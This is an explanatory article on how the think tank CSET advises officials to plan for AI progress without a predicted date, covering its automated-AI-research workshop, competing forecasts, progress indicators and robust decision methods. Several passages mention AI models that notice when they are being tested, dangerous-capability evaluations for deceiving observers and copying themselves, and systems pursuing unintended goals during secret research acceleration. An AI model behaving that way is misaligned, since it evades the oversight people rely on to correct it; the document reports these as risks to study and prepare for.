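# Telling officials that AI progress is uncertain: the approach, its critics and its record

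## What officials are told about the pace of AI, and by whom

Governments making AI policy have to decide how far to prepare for systems that nobody has built yet, and their advisers disagree about when those systems will arrive. Some advisers name a year, while others give odds. A group of policy researchers, most visibly at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, instead tell officials that nobody can predict when advanced AI will arrive and advise them to plan without a date. This advice can be called "uncertainty-first framing" because it starts with how little anyone knows about the pace of progress and bases its recommendations on that uncertainty.

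The people building the technology often sound more certain. Heads of AI companies have predicted when AI systems will match people at most intellectual work, sometimes naming a date only a year or two away. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable models) called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work of improving AI systems. According to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), their letter rests partly on the claim that the companies are close to fully automating that work.

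Government works more slowly. A US agency begins drafting its budget request roughly a year and a half before the money arrives. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), CSET's executive director said that if an automated researcher made ten years of progress in six months, officials would have no time to form a commission, write a report and debate it in the next legislative session. She doesn't expect that to happen but doesn't rule it out. Officials risk spending money and political credit on systems that fail to appear if they trust an early date, or still be hiring when the systems arrive if they trust a late one.

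### Dates, odds and what lies between them

A point forecast gives one date or value, such as "AI will do the whole job of an AI researcher by 2028". It is easy to act on and to check afterwards, but an official who builds a budget around 2028 has no plan for this happening in 2027 or 2035 instead.

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to several dates or outcomes. For example, it might give an AI milestone a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2033 and 80 percent by 2045 (invented figures). An official can then ask whether a precaution is worth taking against a one-in-five risk. Someone has to supply the probabilities, and the official needs a reason to believe them.

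That reason is hard to come by under deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the future or its probabilities. Suppose one adviser extrapolates from the growth of computing power, while another thinks that slow experiments will hold everything back. Averaging their two dates hides what they are really arguing about, which is how progress works. (A coin toss is uncertain too, but everyone agrees on the odds, so nobody would call it deep.)

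Officials who look for better data run into a measurement gap, the difference between what existing tests and disclosures show about AI and what a decision requires. For example, an official may want to know whether an AI company now does its research faster. A test may show that the company's model solves nine in ten programming problems of a certain kind, but even an accurate score doesn't show whether the research has sped up.

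### The think tank

Georgetown launched CSET in 2019 with $55 million over five years from a single philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to the funder's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, for a total of just under $102 million. Other donors have given far less: CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google.org and the Musk Foundation at between $1 million and $10 million, Microsoft below $200,000 and the chipmaker Nvidia below $15,000. CSET's staff of about 50 work inside a university but write for officials. They also brief agencies and congressional staff, testify before committees, and describe themselves in *Who We Are* as "trusted advisors to national security policymakers". The first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence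 community's research agency. Dewey Murdick succeeded him, followed by Helen Toner, who became interim director on 2 September 2025 (*Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025) and has since dropped the "interim". Toner had been at CSET from the start and had earlier worked as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Outside Washington, people know her better as one of the OpenAI board members who voted in 2023 to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

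Open Philanthropy filed its grant to CSET under potential risks from advanced AI, but its staff also listed doubts. They thought advanced AI was so speculative and poorly understood that useful advice might be premature, and they worried that drawing attention to it could bring on regulation too early and do harm. They believed CSET shared their caution. This reluctance to overclaim at the founding is consistent with CSET's rule against lobbying for policies, which still lets its researchers say which actions they think would improve security.

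Toner shows the same reluctance when she talks about forecasts. She told ChinaTalk that most of her team are not "AGI-pilled", meaning they are not persuaded that they should organise their work around artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything a person can). She was hiring for more research on the most advanced systems, but promised that it would not take the form of "CSET predicts AGI in 2027". CSET has worked with numerical forecasts before, though, in a crowd-forecasting project it once ran.

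### Three claims that usually travel together

The framing contains three claims: that nobody can pin down the pace of AI progress, that present measurements cannot settle the dispute about it, and that officials should therefore act in ways that do not depend on a predicted date. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, but readers tend to meet all three at once. For example, CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report, says that experts disagree about how likely runaway automated research is and that the possibility "warrants preparatory action now".

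A person can accept any one of the three claims without the other two. A budget director who accepts only that the pace is unknown today may think a year of good testing would settle the matter, and so decide to pay for the tests and hold off on everything else. A forecaster can agree that today's tests settle nothing and still publish a confident date based on other evidence, such as spending on chips. A senator who is sure that AI will stall, and that the tests already prove it, can accept the third claim and vote for incident reporting on the ground that present systems fail often enough to justify it. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter come close to a real example from the opposite side. They believe that full automation of AI research is near, yet they asked for an option to slow the work down, which a government might want whether full automation comes next spring or in four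 years.

The first claim is also ambiguous, and much of the later argument depends on which meaning is intended. It can mean that officials shouldn't trust any single date, which anyone who forecasts in probabilities already accepts, or that even probabilities are not worth having, which is a much bolder claim. Toner's remarks fit the more modest version. She told ChinaTalk that AI progress may well stay "jagged", with systems very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and that this would make a sudden acceleration less likely. Rapid and even progress, she said, "could still happen, although it's not my best guess." That implies she considers some outcomes more likely than others, so it is fair to ask her how much more likely.

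Ignorance about pace doesn't justify the "therefore" in the third claim. Even if no test can remove that ignorance, it favours acting over waiting only if delay is likely to do more harm than an early step would. The staff at Open Philanthropy in 2019 knew how little anyone could foresee, and it made them worry about regulating too soon.

### Early versions, 2023 and 2024

CSET began to put uncertainty first in its advice only later. In October 2023 Toner, Jessica Ji and colleagues published *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, CSET's report on an online roundtable it had held with Google DeepMind that July. The participants broadly agreed that far more capable systems would follow "within the next few years", and they listed five ways in which developers were already extending chatbots: handling images and sound as well as text, using software tools, reasoning and planning more deeply,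 remembering more, and working with other AI systems. All five have since become ordinary features of commercial AI. This was modest foresight, since the work was already under way, but it shows that people can get the direction right and be useful to officials without naming a year.

The participants were warier about measurement. Companies had begun to run evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, deceiving human observers, or acquiring resources and copying itself. The participants welcomed these as a first step. According to the report, such tests give at best an early indication of some potential risks, and a worrying result could then trigger compulsory reporting and extra safety measures. This is an early form of the second claim, but it falls well short of saying that no test could settle how fast AI is moving. *Levers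 and Ideas*, Google DeepMind's summary of its roundtable series, records a related complaint from the CSET session that most debates about AI's future start from present-day chatbots, with no clear idea of which capabilities might lead from those to whatever comes next.

CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* recommends more technical expertise inside government, requirements for companies to report what their models can do, outside organisations able to test and audit those models, and plans for handling an AI accident. An official could start on any of these without knowing how fast AI will progress. But much of the wording is tentative. Policymakers and developers "should consider" crisis plans, and the two-page summary doesn't say which agency should write one or who would pay.

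Similar work appeared that year. Toner and Timothy Fist ran a separate set of summer workshops with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. One of the two guiding questions in their *Regulating the AI Frontier* was what to require of developers in the near term and what to require later "if AI capabilities continue to grow". They gave no date for the later requirements. The UK government's *Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks* (2023), written ahead of an international AI summit, defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so that the term would keep up with the technology. It also cautioned that future systems might not be based on language models.

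Toner (2024) began *How to Govern AI*, a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, with the uncertainty. Non-experts tell her that they don't understand AI, she said, and experts tell her that they don't either, and nor does anyone else. She gave two reasons why prediction is so hard. First, researchers don't agree on what they are trying to build. The Wright brothers did not know how to make an aeroplane, but everyone knew what it meant to fly. AI experts disagree about whether intelligence is problem-solving, learning, or something that needs emotions or a body, so they also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The old division between narrow AI, built for one task, and general AI stopped being useful once ChatGPT fit neither category. Second, the systems are opaque. Anyone can look inside a neural network, but it consists of up to trillions of numbers being multiplied and added, and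 researchers don't yet have a good way to tell what role all those numbers play.

She then said that AI is already all around us, "so we can't just sit around and wait ..."

The talk makes a good case for governing existing AI but a weaker one for preparing for future AI, because the reason she gives for not waiting is that the technology is already here. Her argument that AI is hard to predict because it is hard to understand is also weaker than it sounds. Life insurers predict deaths fairly well without knowing what will kill any particular customer, and someone might similarly track what AI systems can do from year to year without understanding how they work inside. Her first reason holds up better against that objection, because if people disagree about what counts as arriving, they can't use a trend line to settle when they have arrived. She also said that research into the inner workings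 of neural networks was making progress, and that people might understand them much better in five or ten years.

### Telling planning from putting off

An official can agree with every word of this, thank the briefers and do nothing. From outside, that may look the same as prudence. The test that follows for telling the two apart is this reference's own; neither CSET nor its critics proposed it. A government that has heard that the pace of AI is uncertain is planning if it does at least one of these things:

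- it takes a measure now;
- it sets a trigger, meaning an observation agreed in advance that sets off a response also agreed in advance;
- it names a body, and gives that body both the duty and the money, to get the missing information.

If it does none of them, it defers the decision. "We will look at this again if capabilities advance" fails because nobody has said what would count as an advance or what would follow from one. A study group without a budget also fails. The 2023 idea that a bad evaluation result could lead to compulsory reporting would pass once a legislature had specified which result would trigger which report. The idea that officials should consider a crisis plan passes only when somebody has written the plan or been paid to work out what it should contain.

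Even a trivial measure passes this test, and so does the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress directed and funded to investigate. The commissioners took more than two years, which would matter a great deal in the six-month scenario that Toner described but hardly at all if progress took decades. Passing therefore shows only that officials did something about the uncertainty, not that they did enough. The test applies to officials' actions rather than advisers' proposals, since a think tank can draft excellent triggers that no agency ever adopts.

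## CSET's case: experts disagree and new data may not settle it

CSET set out its case most fully in *When AI Builds AI*, its January 2026 workshop report. Toner had sketched much of it two months before the workshop, in a May 2025 talk called *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025). The talk began with contradictory news about AI. In late 2024, for instance, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was struggling to get good results from ever larger models. On the same day, OpenAI unveiled a new reasoning model, o3, which François Chollet, a well-known sceptic who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, called a significant breakthrough. Toner thought there was some truth in both stories.

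She skipped the usual arguments about when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, because she finds them less productive. She offered three technical questions instead:

- How far can the current way of building AI go? Fifteen years of small and medium-sized improvements have carried it a long way, and company researchers believe they have more to come. But models still make things up, fail unpredictably and can't learn on the job as an employee does.
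- How much can AI improve AI? Google had used its own models to speed up the training of one of them by about 1 percent. In an informal survey, junior researchers put their productivity gain from AI tools at 10 to 150 percent and senior ones at 2 to 30 percent. People still had to check the output for errors, and AI might lack the judgement to choose good experiments.
- Will future systems still be tools? Today's mostly are. However, developers grow them by training instead of assembling them from understood parts, some models notice when someone is testing them, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make them more autonomous.

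Toner used one chart to show how people can share data and still disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In the figures Toner showed, the time horizon was doubling every seven months. People who extend that trend conclude that AI will be doing month-long tasks by about 2030. Others object that a tool that fails half the time isn't much use, that the chart would look far less impressive at a 99 percent success rate, and that METR used only self-contained software and reasoning problems. Both sides accept the measurements, and Toner said that only time would tell who was reading them correctly.

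### The July 2025 workshop

The workshop was about how much AI can improve AI. CSET held it behind closed doors over a day and a half in July 2025, with guests from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The fourteen people who signed the report include Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years and superintelligence follows. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft and Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also signed. Sayash Kapoor took part in the workshop but could not help write the report. He and Arvind Narayanan, both computer scientists at Princeton, had written the best-known reply to such scenarios, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society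 over decades.

The report has five main takeaways:

1. Automated AI research could take the world by surprise and lead to extreme risks, so preparation should start now.
2. The leading companies already use AI to speed up their research, often with models they have not yet released, and they use it more with each new generation.
3. Experts disagree about how far and how fast this will go, and new data may not resolve the disagreement.
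4. Better indicators would be valuable all the same.
5. Carefully designed transparency measures could supply them. At present, outsiders depend on whatever the companies choose to release.

Few people would now dispute the second point. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. These anecdotes show that people in the companies were using AI heavily, but not how much it sped up their research. CSET also cited a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

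CSET gave two reasons why more automation would be dangerous. People would understand less of the research, because AI would produce more of it and leave less time for review. They would also have less time to react to each new capability, whether criminals misused the systems or the systems pursued goals that nobody intended. In the worst case, a company's research accelerates enormously in secret, and outsiders see little until the resulting systems start to act in the world. The guests differed widely on how likely this was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for. Their agreement deserves only moderate weight, because people who think the idea absurd are unlikely to spend a day and a half discussing it.

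### Four pictures of automated research

The guests kept talking past one another because they had different ideas about how automation would proceed. CSET described four of these ideas but did not say how likely it thought each one was.

In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing share of the research. At first this makes research perhaps 20 percent more productive than it would be with people working alone. Better systems then take on harder work, and productivity rises to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times that of people alone. Some kinds of work are hard to automate for a while, but by then research is moving so quickly that these obstacles are soon overcome. Human involvement drops towards zero, and AI becomes far more capable than people.

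The "fizzle" begins the same way. AI takes over more and more of the work, but the resulting discoveries are too small to drive the next round of improvement, and capabilities level off fairly early.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to work out which of the two is more likely in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has been growing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that software efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years. Each doubling of effort then produced two doublings of efficiency. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This doubles the effort, which produces two more doublings of efficiency, so progress speeds up. If the rates are reversed,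 each doubling of efficiency leads to only half of another doubling, and progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson found that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which supports the case for the explosion. But they estimated effort from the number of human researchers. AI companies also bought many more chips over the same years, so some of the progress they attributed to researchers may be due to the extra computing power. Forethought lists two further obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think developers could plausibly get around both.

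The third picture borrows a rule from computer engineering. Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original project time spent on work that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. If a research project takes 100 days and AI can do the work that fills 90 of them, p is 0.9. If AI does that work ten times faster, the 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster than before. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only to about 9.2. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never run more than ten times faster.

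In CSET's scenario, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but it can't devise new research programmes or operate data centres. Those jobs slow everything else down, people stay closely involved, and progress continues "at a manageable pace". Whether the pace is manageable depends on how much these bottlenecks slow research. If research still sped up tenfold, a decade of work would take one year, and a US agency would still be waiting at the end of it for money it had requested at the start.

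The formula also helps to locate the disagreement. If AI is infinitely fast, the ceiling is 10 when it does 90 percent of the work, 100 at 99 percent, and 1,000 at 99.9 percent. These are the same multipliers as in the explosion, so someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects a bottleneck can use the same equation. They disagree about whether AI will be able to automate the last tenth of the work, and then the last hundredth. An official who heard that AI now did 90 percent of the research at some company would know how much had changed, but not who was right about the rest.

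Amdahl's law takes the list of tasks as fixed. The last of the four pictures, the "expanding pie", drops that assumption. As AI takes over old tasks, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people stay at the centre of it. (A programmer who no longer writes code might spend her days deciding which of fifty AI-run experiments to believe, a job that hardly existed before.)

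### Why new data may not decide

All four pictures start with AI doing more of the work and research getting somewhat faster, so early evidence of either fits them all. The guests with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, while the other expected slower progress that levels off with people still ahead in at least some important areas. According to CSET, people in each group hold assumptions that let them treat even contrary evidence as a temporary deviation.

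In 2025, for example, the best models still had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign that the models' general intelligence was limited, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that performance would jump once that software improved.

In the opposite example, someone who expects fast progress points out that AI can do a growing share of research tasks and argues that this will speed up the automation of the rest. A skeptic replies that the automated tasks were unusual to begin with, because they were easy to separate out, describe and mark. If so, getting through them quickly only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that AI can't do.

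Steve Newman, who helped organise the workshop, developed this reply in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (November 2025). He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, solving problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. He later led a project of roughly 100 person-years, which required skills the small project had not taught him, such as spotting one change that would prevent a whole class of faults. Engineers on a big project also learn from each small job and do the next one differently as a result, and that learning is lost if a separate AI agent does each job and then forgets it. Newman concluded that an AI able to handle year-long projects could still fail at much larger ones. He still extended METR's trend line to estimate when software engineering would be fully automated, and got the late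 2030s, or the early 2030s if a recent speed-up continued, but he warned readers not to take either estimate too seriously.

CSET is right that both sides have replies to new evidence, but those replies can be tested. If a model is clumsy with a mouse because of poor software, better software should fix the problem. If AI has only been doing the easy tasks, its progress should slow noticeably when it reaches the messy ones. But the results may come too late for a government that needed a year or two to prepare, and CSET worded its claim accordingly. It says that new data "may be insufficient" and that it will be hard to decide between the two groups in advance, which is a much weaker claim than saying no evidence could ever settle the matter.

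Some of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will change society, rather than how capable it will become. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had warmed to their view after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that they had misunderstood it. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology and laws take a long time to change. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Self-improving AI isn't central to it either, since they think the main obstacles lie outside the systems. This largely supports CSET's point that new data may not settle the disagreement, because a better test of AI's research ability would measure something that one side considers secondary.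 But Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

Larsen, Kapoor and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini spent the workshop looking for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which he finished with Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan and two other *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. All six thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They also didn't expect "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, before 2029, although the *AI 2027* authors only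 barely agreed. The two sides' expectations diverge enormously after that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The Asterisk essay suggests that the two sides give similar odds for much of what will happen before 2029. This is a better reason to doubt that new data will settle the disagreement than the excuses available for failed predictions, because an observation favours one theory over another only if the two gave it different odds. Suppose one side had said there was a 70 percent chance that AI would be running month-long projects by a certain date, and the other had said 40 percent (invented figures). An official who began with no preference and saw it happen should then give the first side about a 64 percent chance of being right. If both sides had said 60 percent, seeing it happen should not change the official's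 view.

The same essay shows that evidence changes people's views, though it usually doesn't move them from one camp to the other. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI (the year by which each thought it as likely as not) of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Seven months later their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The essay attributes the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. A shift of two to four years matters a lot to anyone planning a budget, even if it doesn't settle the underlying dispute. That dispute was not much closer to an end by August 2026. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) still found only limited evidence on whether partial automation was speeding up AI progress in general.

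### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Even if AI research were fully automated, little might change outside AI companies at first. Some workshop attendees thought an AI good enough to run AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought companies would have to gather data and adapt the system for each new field, at considerable cost. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to work with farmers in Iowa for a project with the tractor maker John Deere.

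CSET traced this dispute to two technical questions. The first is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system can learn from a small amount of data. A system that can learn a new job from a few examples will spread through the economy much faster than one that needs a large dataset for each job. The second is about serial experimentation, in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. A system that needs the result from one cell culture before starting the next has to wait for each to grow, however well it reasons. Developers can sometimes get around this by training in simulation, as they already do for many robots, or by building laboratories that run experiments automatically. CSET did not claim to know how many fields this will work in.

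The answer determines how much warning governments get. If research systems learn quickly from little data and can avoid slow experiments, the rest of the world could feel the effects soon after the research is automated. Otherwise there will be a lag, giving officials time to respond. CSET was more hopeful that data could help answer this question. It suggested measuring whether sample efficiency improves as automation increases, how useful training in simulation is in the real world, and how well automated data collection works.

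### What to watch

CSET doubted that data would settle the argument, but its guests agreed that collecting indicators was well worth the effort. CSET sorted the indicators into three groups: general abilities that automated research would probably require, test scores on research tasks, and signs from inside the companies. It then marked which seemed especially feasible to collect now and which would be especially valuable.

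| Indicator | Especially feasible now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **General abilities** | | |
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| Handling "messy" tasks | | Yes |
| Learning new facts and skills on the fly | | Yes |
| **Tests of AI research tasks** | | |
| Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| Conducting experiments | Yes | |
| Coming up with ideas | | |
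| Strategy and leadership | | |
| **Signs inside companies** | | |
| How research spending is divided | | |
| Whom the company hires and lays off | | |
| Size and sophistication of tasks given to AI | | Yes |
| Which tasks research involves | | |
| Gap between internal and released models | Yes | |
| Measured pace of research progress | Yes | Yes |
| Impressions of AI researchers | Yes | Yes |

The general abilities and the test scores may be leading indicators, which change before the outcome of interest does, because a system has to be able to do a job before a company can hand it over. METR's time horizon covers the first row, and CSET considered its fairly steady trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. There was little evidence on the two abilities below it. Test designers tend to avoid messy tasks because they have vague instructions, depend on a lot of background or on other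 people, and are hard to mark.

CSET ranked the research tasks roughly by difficulty. Engineering is the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership, which includes deciding what to work on. Research engineers mostly do the first two, and research scientists the last two. Several benchmarks already existed for engineering, and a few for experiments. One of these, CORE-Bench, tests whether AI systems can reproduce results from 90 scientific papers. CSET knew of none for the two hardest tasks. A realistic test of research leadership would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these secret, and if they published them, the material might end up in a model's training data and spoil the test.

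This limits how much warning the ladder can give. Research can't be fully automated until AI has mastered the top rungs, but data about those rungs may not appear until shortly before that happens. CSET's partial solution was to measure how long AI takes to get from the first rung to the second, and from there to the third, as some indication of when it will reach the top. This won't persuade someone who believes strategy differs in kind from coding, so the earlier disagreement remains.

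Signs from inside companies reflect real use but may lag behind the change. Staff numbers, for example, might stay steady at first because a company whose AI rapidly took over the research might sideline its researchers well before laying any of them off. The pace of research is a more direct sign. Some companies track how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, and if that amount began to fall much faster than before, automation might be the reason. CSET also suggested looking at how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, and at the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be named first author.

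Only three of the fourteen indicators got both marks. METR can track one of them from outside the companies, but for the other two, outsiders depend largely on the companies and their staff. One of those two is researchers' own impressions, which CSET warned can mislead. The indicator that bears most directly on the expanding pie, whether people keep finding new kinds of work to do, got no mark. The list, which CSET called incomplete, is a sensible place to start. But an official who collected only the easy items would learn much more about coding and long tasks than about whether AI can direct research.

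### What CSET asked of officials

CSET called for preparation now, but it also reported that the discussions "did not settle on strong policy recommendations" because of the uncertainty about automated research. These positions are consistent, since a person can be sure that a risk deserves preparation but unsure which preparation is best. Still, an official looking for priorities gets a list of options without a ranking. The call for preparation also needs more support than CSET gave it. Governments prepare for few of the many possible disasters, so someone has to judge this one likely enough, or bad enough, to deserve the money ahead of the others. CSET described how bad it could be but gave no figure for its likelihood, not even a rough minimum.

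CSET gave transparency the most attention. Companies could disclose important indicators voluntarily or under a legal duty, giving sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public. CSET pointed to existing channels such as companies' voluntary partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. If those proved insufficient, the government could compel disclosure under the Defense Production Act or new powers. CSET also suggested protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, because most existing protections cover people who report illegal conduct, and an alarming research programme may be legal.

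CSET also said that companies need better risk management for models they use only internally, and that lawmakers should consider whether their rules cover such models, since the EU's AI Act may not reach those used outside the EU. Governments could take low-regret measures, which are worthwhile whether progress is fast or slow, such as strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They could also use controls on computing power to slow rivals' automated research, and gather intelligence on foreign companies that disclose nothing. CSET warned against assuming that openly available models will stay close behind the best private ones, because automated research could widen the gap.

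CSET worried that compulsory disclosure might backfire. Some guests with government experience said that companies had been willing to share information with agencies informally. A legal duty could put company lawyers in charge of what is disclosed and make everyone more guarded. It could also write into law a list of questions that soon becomes outdated. CSET therefore suggested that officials use softer methods where they can, such as informal requests and invited testimony.

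The worry is reasonable, but it rests on the impressions of a few people, and CSET supplied much of the case against it. CSET called the information that companies release voluntarily "patchy" and noted that they have little incentive to collect some of it and may publish selectively to attract investors. Informal sharing also doesn't inform people outside the agencies involved. A legislature could limit the damage by requiring a short list of basic figures and leaving everything else to conversation, which is close to CSET's two-tier idea.

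The two rival camps were firmer on this point than the workshop participants. In their Asterisk essay, they agreed that frontier developers "should be required" to be open about their safety measures and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the developers' systems. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they wanted information about the latest capabilities to get from the companies to the public quickly. CSET's workshop participants had not agreed on whether disclosure should be compulsory or how much the public should see.

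## How to plan without a date

An official whose plan worked tolerably well under all four of CSET's pictures of automated research wouldn't need to know which one was right. Engineers plan this way for earthquakes. They can't predict when the next one will strike or how strong it will be, so they design bridges to withstand a wide range of them. If AI policy can work the same way, officials can plan without knowing how fast AI will progress. Researchers at RAND, a research institute in California that advises the US government, published a method for planning this way more than twenty years ago.

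### Plans that hold up in many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed a method called robust decision making for deep uncertainty, which they define to include disagreement about goals as well as about models and probabilities. They proposed that officials, who usually ask what the long-term future will bring, ask instead which actions today would serve their long-term interests across all the futures they can't rule out.

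Lempert and colleagues recount that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to be a long day's work. A few predicted fairly well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would. A planner at the time would have done better to consider all the essays and look for a policy that would work acceptably in most of the futures they described.

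RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* divides the method into four steps, which analysts repeat until the officials are satisfied:

1. **Structure the decision.** The people involved list the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways they would judge success, and how they think all these are connected.
2. **Generate cases.** A computer runs each proposed plan through hundreds or even millions of futures. A future qualifies if nothing that people know rules it out.
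3. **Find the weak spots.** Analysts search the results for groups of futures in which a plan does badly.
4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** Officials decide whether fixing a weakness is worth what it costs. If it is, they revise the plan and start again.

To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues calculate regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for a particular future:

regret = result of the best plan for that future − result of the chosen plan

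A robust plan will seldom be the best one for the future that occurs, but it has small regret, meaning that it does almost as well as the best plan would, in nearly every future. This holds whichever party's idea of success the analysts use.

They tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They started with fixed policies, from no change to a crash effort, and found that none was robust. After rejecting several more candidates, they arrived at a plan with ten-year environmental targets, yearly adjustments to meet them, and a "safety valve" that limited the cost. This plan did well across a wide range of futures on four measures of success. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises, tested the plan against those too, and described the few futures in which it still failed. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) later recommended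 the safety valve for climate policy and observed that people facing this much uncertainty often do nothing, or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

The plan that succeeded was a rule for changing policy as events unfolded. Such a rule needs something to measure each year and enough time to act on the measurement. Climate policymakers usually have both, but AI policymakers may not.

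### The price decides who agrees

A small example shows what this kind of reasoning can do for AI policy. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that fast AI progress would cause a loss of 20 unless the government had taken a certain measure beforehand, and that slow progress would cause no loss. The measure is worth buying if the expected saving is larger than the cost:

probability of fast progress > cost of the measure ÷ loss it averts

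If the measure costs 1, the bar is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. Suppose one adviser thinks the chance of fast progress is 10 percent and another thinks it is 60 percent. Both estimates are above the bar, so both advisers should tell the official to buy the measure, even if they never agree on the odds. If the only measure that works costs 8, the bar rises to 40 percent and they should give opposite advice.

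| Cost of the measure | Expected result for the adviser at 10% | Expected result for the adviser at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain of 1 | Gain of 11 |
| 8 | Loss of 6 | Gain of 4 |

Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which an analyst who uses probabilities asks how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. If they would have to change a lot, people don't need to resolve their disagreement about the odds.

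Whether a measure is worth its cost also depends on how well it works. If the measure that costs 1 prevents only a quarter of the loss, it saves 5, and the bar rises to 20 percent. The adviser whose estimate is 10 percent should now oppose it. A high cost matters less if the measure is useful whatever happens with AI. Suppose the measure that costs 8 strengthens computer networks and saves 7 by stopping ordinary criminals. Its net cost is then 1, and the bar falls to 5 percent. RAND analysts made a related point in 2026, arguing that resilience to AI incidents could give a company or a country a strategic advantage as well as making it safer.

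Officials can choose without stating a probability by keeping their largest possible regret as small as they can, but this rule still implies one. If they skip the measure that costs 8 and progress is fast, they lose 20 when they could have lost 8, so their regret is 12. If they buy it and progress is slow, their regret is 8. Under the rule, they should therefore buy it. They should buy any measure that costs less than 10, which is the same choice someone who put the chance of fast progress at 50 percent would make. The adviser who put the chance at 10 percent could rightly object that the rule assumes a probability without stating it. Lempert and colleagues drew on this rule but didn't adopt it outright. They warned that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and that people can manipulate it by misstating their views.

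Uncertainty about pace is therefore a good reason for officials to take cheap measures, but it doesn't help them decide on expensive ones. Even the cheap measures require a judgment that the chance of fast progress is above the 5 percent threshold. An official who accepts the stronger version of the first claim, that probabilities about AI are not worth having at all, can't make that judgment.

### Would the warning come in time?

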